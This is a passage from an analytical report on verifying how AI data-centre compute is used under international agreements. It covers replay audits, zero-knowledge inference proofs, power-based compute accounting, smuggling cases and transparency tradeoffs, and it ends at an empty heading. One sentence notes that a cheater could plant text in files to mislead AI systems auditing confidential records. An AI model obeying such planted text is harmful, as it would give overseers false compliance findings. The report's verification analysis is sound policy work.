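DiFR, a statistical test also in Cankaya's survey, avoids both burdens. It replays a finished reply and tests whether the differences are small enough to be ordinary noise. The verifier can process all the tokens of a known reply together, which is much faster than generating them one by one. According to Cankaya, the method can detect changes to a model's number format and any other change that disturbs the numbers at least as much. A smaller change could pass, so the test is more useful for finding a substituted model than for ruling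 out every form of tampering.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes the obstacles to repeatable inference. The summary gives no error rates, and it lists evidence about training, including the amount of computing used, as a direction for future research.

### Re-execution without a shared trusted cluster

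Rival states may never agree on a cluster to run the replays. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics for inspecting nuclear warheads that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The MIRI working paper therefore proposes a system in which each side needs to trust only its own computers.

The system has two parts, one to record evidence and one to examine it. When a customer's request reaches a group of a few hundred accelerators, a splitter (little more than two glass fibres fused together) copies the light in the network cable to a small device called a tap. The tap hashes the traffic in blocks without interpreting it. Both sides receive the hashes, and the owner recalculates them to check that the tap has sent nothing else. The owner keeps the traffic itself and can write a manifest, which lists the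 hashes that belong to each job.

Weeks later, the verifier selects some hashes at random. The owner loads the matching data into an isolated set of machines inside its own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. This "auditing environment" contains at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the work and tests whether the original work followed the agreed rules. A result leaves the environment only if all the clusters agree, and it may contain nothing more than a list of the hashes that passed.

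The clusters need fast accelerators to replay large models, and even the side that supplies an accelerator may not be able to rule out a hidden flaw in it. Cankaya proposes using a much simpler device to control each accelerator. This device gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the result that the owner claims. Without that result to copy, a compromised accelerator has to do the calculation to pass the check.

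#### What a failed check means

If the owner can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the replay gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the job or recorded the wrong software version, or a component may have failed. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the environment and the two sides investigate the clusters.

Some replays will inevitably fail to match even when the owner has reported the work honestly. If one honest replay in 10,000 failed and the verifier ran 10,000 a day, it would see about one unexplained failure a day. Treating each as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but if the owner could always blame a fault, cheating would carry little risk. Cankaya proposes that, before the agreement starts, the two sides measure the normal failure rate and settle how investigations will proceed. They would also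 limit the number of faults they tolerate from the verifier's machines, because each deliberate fault could secretly reveal one bit of the owner's data.

#### How much of the system exists

Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and published it partly so that specialists would point out mistakes. No experiment has confirmed its targets, which are for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, preferably less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

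Some of the parts are in use elsewhere. The Frankfurt stock exchange records its network traffic with 60 commercial devices, and nuclear inspectors have had prototype systems that analyse secret measurements and show only whether a warhead passed. But connecting such parts into a system that can withstand a hostile state is a much larger task. Cankaya lists open questions about nearly every part of it, including how to supply power to the auditing machines securely.

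The design also suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can answer requests with little outside communication, so taps on the links into and out of the group capture the useful evidence. For a large training run, the monitored group would have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle much faster internal links, probably by recording random samples. This limitation matters for usage reports because most legal thresholds concern training.

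Cankaya argues that a FLOP total, or the split between training and inference, provides too little information to verify rules about which models may run and for what purposes. That seems right for such rules, but a government that only wants to know whether a training run passed 10^26 FLOP needs less information. It might accept checkpoints and a few hundred replays without a record of every customer's request.

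### Amodo Design's tests

According to Cankaya, the engineering company Amodo Design is testing some of the hardware that this kind of verification would need. It is comparing network taps on reliability, added delay and whether the link still gets a strong enough signal. It is now investigating whether simple glass splitters work on links that carry 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. If they do, it may be possible to monitor the fast connections used in training fairly soon and at a realistic cost.

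The other project is a memory wipe, which uses the same kind of challenge as the memory probe that Monfared and colleagues tried on an H100. The wipe fills all of a machine's memory with random data so that a replay can start from a known state. Wiping the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives hours. Cankaya describes Amodo's experiments as early-stage. They test whether a verifier can collect good evidence and clear a machine, but not how often a replay would catch a false report.

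Thomas Milton, Amodo's co-founder, discussed verification technology on the podcast *80,000 Hours* on 23 October 2026. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs*, recommends the interview as an introduction to the field. David, who is not an expert, thinks the technical tools aren't ready to use, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen for permitted work once better tools were available.

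### Cryptographic proof with FlashProve

A cryptographic proof could make the second run unnecessary. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover shows that it knows some secret w for which a public calculation C gives the stated result:

C(x, w) = y.

For a language model, C is the model's structure, x is the prompt, y is the reply and w is the weights. The proof convinces the verifier that the equation holds without revealing w or requiring a trusted cluster.

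The obstacle has been the amount of computing needed to produce the proof. FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the AI developer Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, produces proofs much faster. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

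The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint. This takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. The provider can then produce a proof for any reply, and the customer checks the proof against the commitment. These are Anthropic's own measurements:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of proof | 18.78 MB |
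| Time to check it, without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| GPU time, compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times as much across runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

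Proving every reply would still require about 70 to 95 times as many GPUs as the service itself. If the verifier instead asks for proofs of one request in 10,000, the extra GPU time is less than 1%. As with re-execution, the provider must commit to all its replies before the verifier chooses which ones to check.

Cankaya calculated that, for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 GPUs running zkLLM could produce about 11,000 proofs of sampled requests a day. zkLLM is an older proof system that took 803 seconds per proof on a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false. One H100 running FlashProve could produce about 9,300 proofs a day, enough for the same confidence that less than 0.032% were false. FlashProve therefore needs about a hundredth of the hardware for a similar guarantee on a much larger model,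 though the comparison is rough because the older proofs covered twice as many tokens and ran on a weaker GPU.

Re-execution still takes far less computing than a proof. An efficient replay takes about as much GPU time as the original work, and the computing needed for one proof could run dozens of replays. But a proof lets the owner avoid loading its weights into a machine the verifier controls.

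### Proving the model that customers use

FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers and picks tokens by a fixed rule, while commercial services normally use fractional numbers and some randomness. When researchers compared 192 replies generated with fractional arithmetic to the whole-number model's preferred tokens, none matched at every position, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An owner would therefore have to serve the whole-number version for these strict proofs to describe what customers received. FlashProve also has a test that permits some deviations, but passing it doesn't establish how the text was produced.

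The prototype works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens. It hides the model's weights but not its structure. Infobae reports that Anthropic warns the time taken to produce a proof could reveal something about the weights. The researchers used the proof-checking language Lean to verify the protocol's mathematics. Help Net Security notes that this verification doesn't cover the program that generates the proofs, and that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly.

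Two other systems from the same month make different compromises. *Sable* (2026) describes proofs of 134.8 MiB for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, which one processor core can check in 19 seconds. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now the system suits models whose weights are already public. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove replies from ordinary commercial services, including those that use fractional numbers and random sampling. If the claim holds up, the system would remove the main incompatibility. In tests on five models, it did not wrongly reject any of about 3.8 million blocks and rows of calculations. Those tests concern honest work, and Song relies on proofs in Lean to show that the system resists cheating. Song is a single independent researcher, and outside experts would need to test the claims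 before a regulator relied on them.

### What a proof about one reply leaves out

A valid FlashProve proof links a reply to a commitment, but the customer still needs someone trustworthy to confirm which model the commitment represents. The proof also covers only the token positions selected for checking. As Ticong explains, the main benchmark checked one generated token per request, and the rest of such a reply could have come from any source. In tests, checking every token in the replies caused no measurable loss of speed, so a verifier has little reason to accept a proof that covers fewer.

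Even a proof of every token contains nothing about which chip produced the reply or when. Using two operations per active parameter for each token, a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick takes

2 × (17 × 10^9) × 1,024 ≈ 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, one chip in the example cluster does that much work in less than a tenth of a second, so it could process about a million such requests a day. If it processed half a million and spent the rest of the day training a forbidden model, every proof would still be valid. The owner could also produce the replies on undeclared chips and use the declared ones only for training.

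An owner could hide other work in the time it reports spending on proofs. An owner that proves 1% of its requests spends nearly as much GPU time on proofs as on serving customers. FlashProve doesn't prove how long the proving took, so the owner could overstate this time and use the difference for other work. To detect this, the verifier would need to know how fast the owner's chips can produce proofs and compare that with the number of proofs it received.

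A proof about training would help more directly with checking a usage report. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are studying how to prove how much computing went into a model. If they succeed, an owner could prove that a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train without revealing its weights. The verifier would still have to account for the other 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that the example cluster performed in the same 90 days.

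## How can a verifier find use that nobody reported?

Re-execution and cryptographic proofs test only declared work, so an owner would leave a forbidden job out of its report. It could run the job on chips the verifier knows about, during hours missing from the records, or on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems because the verifier can use arithmetic to check for unreported use of known chips but has to search for unknown ones.

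### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could check compliance with an agreement without the other layers.

| Layer | How it could expose undeclared work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of everything they run | Basic versions are common, but probably breakable |
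| Network taps | Traffic between chips doesn't match the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power or heat readings don't match the declared jobs | Simple sensors exist; methods for interpreting them are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a violation | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict each other or the report | Could start soon |
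| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal it | Already in use |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses its staff carefully. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the other three until research advances much further. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort, in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

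Each layer also makes the others harder to evade. For example, a state that wants to falsify power readings needs engineers to do it, and any of them might report it.

### Compute accounting on known clusters

If the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing that the known chips could have done, those chips can't also have run a large secret job. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this compute accounting with sensors outside the chips, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chips' own counters.

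#### Counting hours

The simplest method counts the hours in which each chip was active, for example with an electricity meter on the supply to each server. The verifier then works out how many of those hours the declared work would have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

The owner of the example cluster declares 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days (6.22 × 10^25 before rounding). Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. If the verifier believes that nobody could run this kind of job at more than 60% utilisation, the declared work explains

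6.22 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.6) ≈ 28.8 million chip-hours.

The 20,000 chips were active for 43.2 million chip-hours. Reported use accounts for all but 14.4 million of these, a third of the total, in which the chips could have done another 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The meters would show the same number of active hours whether the chips did the declared work at 40% for all 90 days, or did it at 60% for 60 days and trained a secret model for the other 30. The owner may be honest, since 40% is ordinary for training.

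The result depends heavily on what the verifier accepts about efficiency and idle time. This table gives the unexplained computing in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Best achievable utilisation | No idle time | 9 idle days | 18 idle days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

If the verifier accepts 40% as the best achievable, nothing is left to explain. If it accepts 60%, the owner could still explain everything by persuading the verifier that its chips had stood idle for 30 days. The verifier should therefore determine idle time only from the meters.

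Whether the gap matters depends on the rule's compute threshold. With a 60% ceiling on utilisation, the declared and unexplained work total 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cluster can't have passed 10^26 FLOP in those 90 days. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the gap is enough compute to train three forbidden models. To bring the gap below 10^25 FLOP without any idle time, the verifier would need to be sure that the job couldn't have run above about 46% utilisation.

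Estimating utilisation this precisely is difficult. Baker and colleagues say training at around 50% is already common, but that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The verifier could narrow this range by looking at similar jobs on similar clusters or by modelling the job in detail. It could also help an inefficient owner reach the assumed utilisation, and perhaps pay the owner for the effort involved. A rival state might be reluctant to help, since doing so would speed up the other side's training.

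#### Counting operations

The verifier can instead estimate how many operations the chips performed from the power they drew:

total operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The second factor changes over time with the number format, the chip's clock speed, memory traffic and cooling, so in practice the verifier has to add up the result moment by moment. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

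The estimate includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory, which an owner may leave out of its declaration. In training, repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter for each token to eight. A verifier using the sensors would then estimate the owner's 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP as 8.3 × 10^25. If the verifier always allows for this much repetition, an owner that repeats nothing could hide 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of unreported use. An agreement could limit or forbid repetition, but a ban would make training considerably less efficient. The method works better for inference, which normally involves no repetition.

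Power readings may also fit more than one explanation. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers. The readings from the first fit either 100 FLOP of job A or 200 FLOP of job B, and the readings from the second fit either 200 FLOP of A or 100 FLOP of B. The owner claims the smaller figure for each server, declaring 100 FLOP of each job when the servers actually did 200 of each. The verifier could reject any set of claims that implies wasted capacity in this way.

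If the estimate met Lucid Computing's target of a 10% error, the uncertainty would be a fifth of the gap that counting hours leaves at a 60% ceiling. But nobody has yet shown that accuracy against an owner who is trying to cheat.

#### Comparing patterns

The remaining method is to check whether each chip's power use and data traffic rise and fall as they should for the declared job. The verifier learns the expected pattern by running the job on its own hardware or by modelling it, and counts an hour as explained only if the pattern fits. This could expose an owner who had found a way to train faster than the verifier thought possible, since the new software would probably leave a different trace. Baker and colleagues list as an open question whether an owner could compress the declared job into fewer hours while keeping its pattern.

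#### Where to put the sensors

A few ordinary electricity meters can measure the power use of a whole data centre, but the verifier has to subtract the power used by cooling, other processors and network equipment. A sensor for every chip is more precise, but it might require a change to the server's design, and large agreements would need millions of sensors. One sensor per rack is a possible compromise.

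The owner could also power the chips from a hidden cable or an unmetered generator, so someone has to inspect the wiring. The cooling equipment gives a rough check, because the electricity the chips use leaves the building as heat.

### Filling the gap with work that never ran

An owner that knows about compute accounting has a reason to exaggerate its permitted work. It could declare the same job several times, submit code containing calculations it never performed, or choose questions whose answers it can predict without running the model. Re-execution may not catch this because the declared inputs do produce the declared outputs.

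Baker and colleagues suggest limiting duplicates and requiring intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider code padded with pointless calculations the hardest to deal with. The verifier could use software to look for such calculations, or check whether the model is as good as it should be given the amount of computing it supposedly took.

The verifier can also limit what the chips can do during unexplained hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group exchange data at full speed, but the group's connection to the outside is too slow to carry much more than the text of questions and answers. Training across many groups would be very inefficient. This method requires physical access and small hardware changes, but not access to the owner's code. It would suit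 a data centre that claims to do only inference, but a declared training cluster couldn't work with such slow connections.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Compute accounting resembles how nuclear inspectors account for material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 510 kg, but inspectors measure 508 kg. They have to decide whether weighing and sampling errors can explain the 2 kg difference or whether someone may have taken material.

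In compute accounting, capacity corresponds to a nuclear plant's opening stock, and declared work corresponds to its shipments. But unlike unused compute capacity, the material left in a nuclear plant can be measured again if the figures don't add up. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to ambiguous findings by taking a new physical inventory, even though this is slow and expensive.

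Unused computing time leaves nothing physical to measure later, so if a chip is idle on 3 August, a verifier cannot find that day's unused capacity in October. The verifier has only the readings that someone took at the time, and cannot fill a gap in them unless the chip has a counter that the verifier trusts.

The discrepancy is also much larger on the cluster, where, with a 60% ceiling, it is a third of all the computation the chips could have done, compared with 0.4% of the expected stock in the nuclear example. A thief has to get nuclear material out of the plant, whereas a secretly trained model of 400 billion parameters takes up 0.8 TB and fits on one disk. The nuclear method works best for tracking the chips themselves, which inspectors can recount whenever they like.

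Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to findings that stay ambiguous. The verifier could ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, and then investigate the suspicious site more closely. Next it could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. The parties could also apply part of a penalty, so that an owner can't build a large violation out of many small, doubtful ones. If an agreement relied only on counting hours, the parties would use these procedures constantly, because honest owners leave a gap of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

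### Searching for unknown clusters

This arithmetic applies only to clusters that the verifier knows about. The search for others usually starts from records of chips, buildings or people.

#### Chips that nobody can place

Subtracting the chips whose location is known from all chips sold gives an upper limit on how many could be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million would be enough for 225 clusters of the example's size. Epoch could name the buildings for only 15% of the total, about 3 million chips.

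Most of the untraced chips are presumably in ordinary data centres whose owners had no reason to publicise them. A government could find more of them than researchers who rely on public sources, by demanding several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels. That claim seems right for a country that imports its chips, but much less certain for one that makes its own.

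Smuggling makes a verifier lose track of chips. Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, far more than prosecutors have described in court. *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China* (The Straits Times, 2025) describes one case in which prosecutors said that a sham property company in Florida had sent 400 older A100 chips to China, and that they had stopped two later shipments. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months. At $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 H100s, roughly the number needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days without any declared chips.

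*How to Catch a GPU* points out that if an agreement could stop new chips from disappearing, the verifier would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began.

#### Buildings and electricity

A verifier can use satellite images to look for large data centres that nobody reported. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. Power lines also help, since a large site needs connections like those of an aluminium smelter. Both are weaker evidence at smaller sites.

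The example cluster would use about 20 megawatts, so a satellite should find it. A hidden cluster of 10,000 similar chips, just at the limit of satellite detection, would pass 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation and 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months. Satellites are therefore fairly useful for enforcing the 10^26 threshold but of little use for the 10^25 threshold.

An owner could also divide a large cluster among several small buildings. Training across distant sites used to be impractical, but Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that it will soon be nearly as efficient as training at one site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives this as one reason to track chips rather than look for secret data centres.

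Finding a building doesn't show what is inside. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate, with 70% confidence, that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and many of them do no AI work. Harack and colleagues think that, without another state's cooperation, a verifier can learn broadly what that state is doing, such as investing in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what its computers are calculating.

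#### People who know

A verifier may learn of a secret project from the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built and maintained the data centres. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 95%, compared with 39% for 50 people. Assuming independence is generous, since a state can select loyal staff, watch them all and tell most of them very little. AI that writes code and runs experiments also reduces the number of people a project needs.

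A whistleblower programme would have to protect people whose employer may control their computers and phones. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly spend the same length of time in an office secured by the verifier, so that nobody can tell who reported something. While there, they could also read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who doesn't know of any violation might still notice that the declaration lists three times as many chips for her project as it had.

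Intelligence agencies can look for unreported accelerator use without the owner's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, and other countries then have to trust its claim. The 2026 accusation against Moonshot raises this difficulty.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), Megaspeed became an Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, after telling Nvidia that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was a major customer. It brought servers to Malaysia and sold Alibaba computing time on them, which was legal. The Journal also reports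 that some of the servers later went to a company in Shanghai, in breach of US export controls.

The US Commerce Department says its monitoring systems detected signs of diversion in 2024. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police the next month. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed around the same time. The Justice Department has since opened a criminal investigation, but the two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their statement.

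Much of the public evidence comes from trade and company records. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026) cites customs data showing that a Malaysian sister company of Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment with Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. That would buy 160,000 H100s at $30,000 each, though servers and networking account for part of the spending. Megaspeed's LinkedIn page lists two to ten employees.

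Megaspeed denied wrongdoing in December 2025 and said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia said the same month that its own review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. When the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several related companies on its trade blacklist in November 2026, Megaspeed gave a more cautious answer, saying that it was investigating whether it had complied with the export controls, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed*.

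Usage reports would have helped with only part of this. A report naming Alibaba as a customer would have shown officials how much computing a Chinese company was renting, but that business was legal. For the servers that allegedly went to Shanghai, officials would have needed to know their location. If a server in Malaysia had regularly timed signed replies from each chip, the replies would have stopped or taken too long once the chips left. A monthly report from Megaspeed would have added little, because the company could have kept listing the missing servers as busy. Inspections can also miss a diversion if nobody compares every chip in the building with the full list of purchases.

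### Kimi K3 and the servers in Thailand

Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes the post. Kratsios stated Moonshot's access to the chips as fact, but the training only as likely.

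After BIS issued its rule on rented computing in November, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation did not make that distinction. Citing the White House, he told Hindustan Times that Thailand had hosted the servers Moonshot "used to train its Kimi K3 model".

Journalists heard different accounts of which chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. Bloomberg's sources said that it used 20,000 Nvidia H200s, an older type, from Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba disputed the type of chip but not the deal, according to The Next Web. Three people told The Information that the training had used Nvidia chips including Blackwells, the generation that includes the GB300. *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Asianet Newsable's summary of that report, adds that Moonshot combined computing from at least two Chinese cloud companies because neither had enough Blackwells,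 and that its engineers improved the connections between the separate data centres. If so, splitting a large training run between sites is already practical, and satellite searches for one huge building are less reliable than they were.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a developer can use several clusters for one model. But nobody has published evidence of how much of the training happened on which chips. Moonshot did not comment on the accusation, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless, according to MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026).

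Infobae, citing CNBC, also describes talks this year about renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips to Moonshot in Europe. The talks came to light because four people spoke to a journalist. Two sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve customers, and a third knew of interest in training as well. No source said that the parties had signed a deal.

A usage report from the data centre in Thailand could have confirmed or refuted part of the accusation if it named the real customer and not an intermediary. A trustworthy meter would have shown how heavily the GB300s were used. To connect that use with Kimi K3, a verifier would also have needed a training record that identified the chips, and the code and data to re-run parts of the training. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, but they contain no record of the chips that produced them.

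## What does reporting expose, and would the parties accept it?

A usage report from the data centre in Thailand would have helped Washington check its accusation against Moonshot. It could also have told American officials who the data centre's other customers were and how much computing each rented. Evidence that reassures a verifier may be just as useful to a competitor, a spy or a military planner, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff.

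| Entry in a report | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Roughly how ambitious the developer's next model is |
| Utilisation | How efficient its training software is |
| Daily readings | When training runs start, fail and finish |
| Customers | Who depends on the data centre, perhaps including the military |
| Chip list and address | How much computing a country has, and where an attack would do most damage |
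| Network and power readings | How the chips work together, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Code, data and checkpoints | The training method, and the model itself |

Some entries look harmless alone but reveal more when a rival combines them with other information. The total of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the example cluster doesn't show how large the model is or how much text it was trained on. But if a rival learns from another source that the model has 400 billion parameters, it can divide the total by six times that number to find that the model was trained on about 26 trillion tokens, which the developer may have wanted to keep secret.

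*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, gives similar examples about states. Records of when chips are available and when they fail may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also combine usage data with satellite images, hiring and publications to estimate when a new model is due. The rival can store the data and analyse it later with better AI, so the owner has to consider future risks too.

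### Ways to reveal less

The simplest restriction is a yes-or-no answer. The verifier asks whether a training run has passed 10^26 FLOP, and a trusted device answers without giving the total. Zero-knowledge proofs such as FlashProve's apply the same idea to model weights.

Repeated questions can undo this protection. The example cluster can do at most 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the verifier may choose a new threshold each time, every answer halves the range in which the total could lie, and ten answers narrow it to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

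A bare "no" is also hard to check. A verifier can compare a total with the electricity the chips used, but a "no" fits any total below the threshold. Such an answer would also miss the split violation described earlier, in which an owner does 5 × 10^25 FLOP on each of two clusters, because "no" would be true for each cluster.

Another option is to report only totals for a whole company or country, which hides the capacity of each site. The verifier then doesn't know which building to inspect when something looks wrong. Totals can also reveal a site's capacity. Suppose a country reports 200,000 accelerators in June and 220,000 in July, and satellite images show that it opened one data centre in between. The new site probably has 20,000 accelerators.

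Sensitive records can instead stay on the owner's premises, where machines examine them and release only the conclusion. The auditing environment in Cankaya's design works this way. A report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes "AI inspectors", AI systems that would read a company's confidential files, report whether the company had kept to the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. They could check things that no meter can measure, but both sides would have to trust the same AI system, and a cheater might plant text in the files to mislead it. The verifier could re-examine the evidence later only if the owner had kept it.

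Open designs address a different worry, that a monitoring device collects more than its makers admit. Publishing the design lets the owner's engineers look for hidden functions, but it also lets a cheater look for weaknesses. Neither side can easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published design. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post about Cankaya's system, says that chips both sides trust are probably a non-starter, but that adversaries can agree to physical inspection. The system's optical splitters contain no electronics, so an inspector has much less to worry about, although each splitter captures only the traffic on its own cable.

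### Chips and controlled medicines

Critics of Plan A, which would have the United States and China register and inspect AI chips, called it a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten compares the plan's rules with US regulation of potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people who don't use or handle these medicines hardly notice the rules. Alexander concedes that doctors and patients face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent.

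The comparison works well for the chip registry. A few large companies make and buy most of the chips, so the government would have fewer businesses to inspect than it does for medicines.

The pharmacy comparison works less well for the rest of the plan. A regulator can stop a pharmacy from selling Xanax but can't remotely disable pills it has already sold, whereas Plan A would eventually let either government halt chips anywhere in the system. Accelerators also process other people's information, and detailed usage records could include private conversations. The pharmacy database contains private information too, so it is evidence that people will tolerate some surveillance for a purpose they accept.

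Critics also fear that the rules would spread. Alexander answers that ordinary computers would be exempt, since an H100 costs about $40,000 and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. But the plan also suggests limiting or redesigning consumer chips if their production seems likely to reach about twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. The plan would also stop large companies from training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, after 2030. Alexander acknowledges that this would reduce freedom. The rule shows how governments could use a system for counting chips to control what developers publish.

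### The burden on honest companies

Hoefer objects that location tracking would burden honest American companies more than smugglers, and would rather have the government vet customers, supervise resellers and monitor cloud infrastructure more closely.

His objection has some force, because monitoring equipment costs the same whether or not the owner is honest. At $30,000 each, the 20,000 chips in the example cost $600 million. Cankaya's target of 10% of that would allow up to $60 million for the equipment, and the preferred target of 1% would allow up to $6 million.

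Hoefer's alternatives would also burden honest companies, though, and in some ways expose more about them. He wants to know who acquires chips and "how they are being used", which would require customer records and probably usage reports. These reveal more about a business than knowing that its chips are in Singapore.

Governments can reduce the burden by exempting small clusters and by giving companies something in return. For example, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule spared approved data centres from needing a licence for each shipment. Competition between countries is harder to deal with. The Institute for Progress thinks the United States could enforce limits on its own companies today through the threat of legal action, but warns that doing so alone might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies.

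### Nvidia's objection

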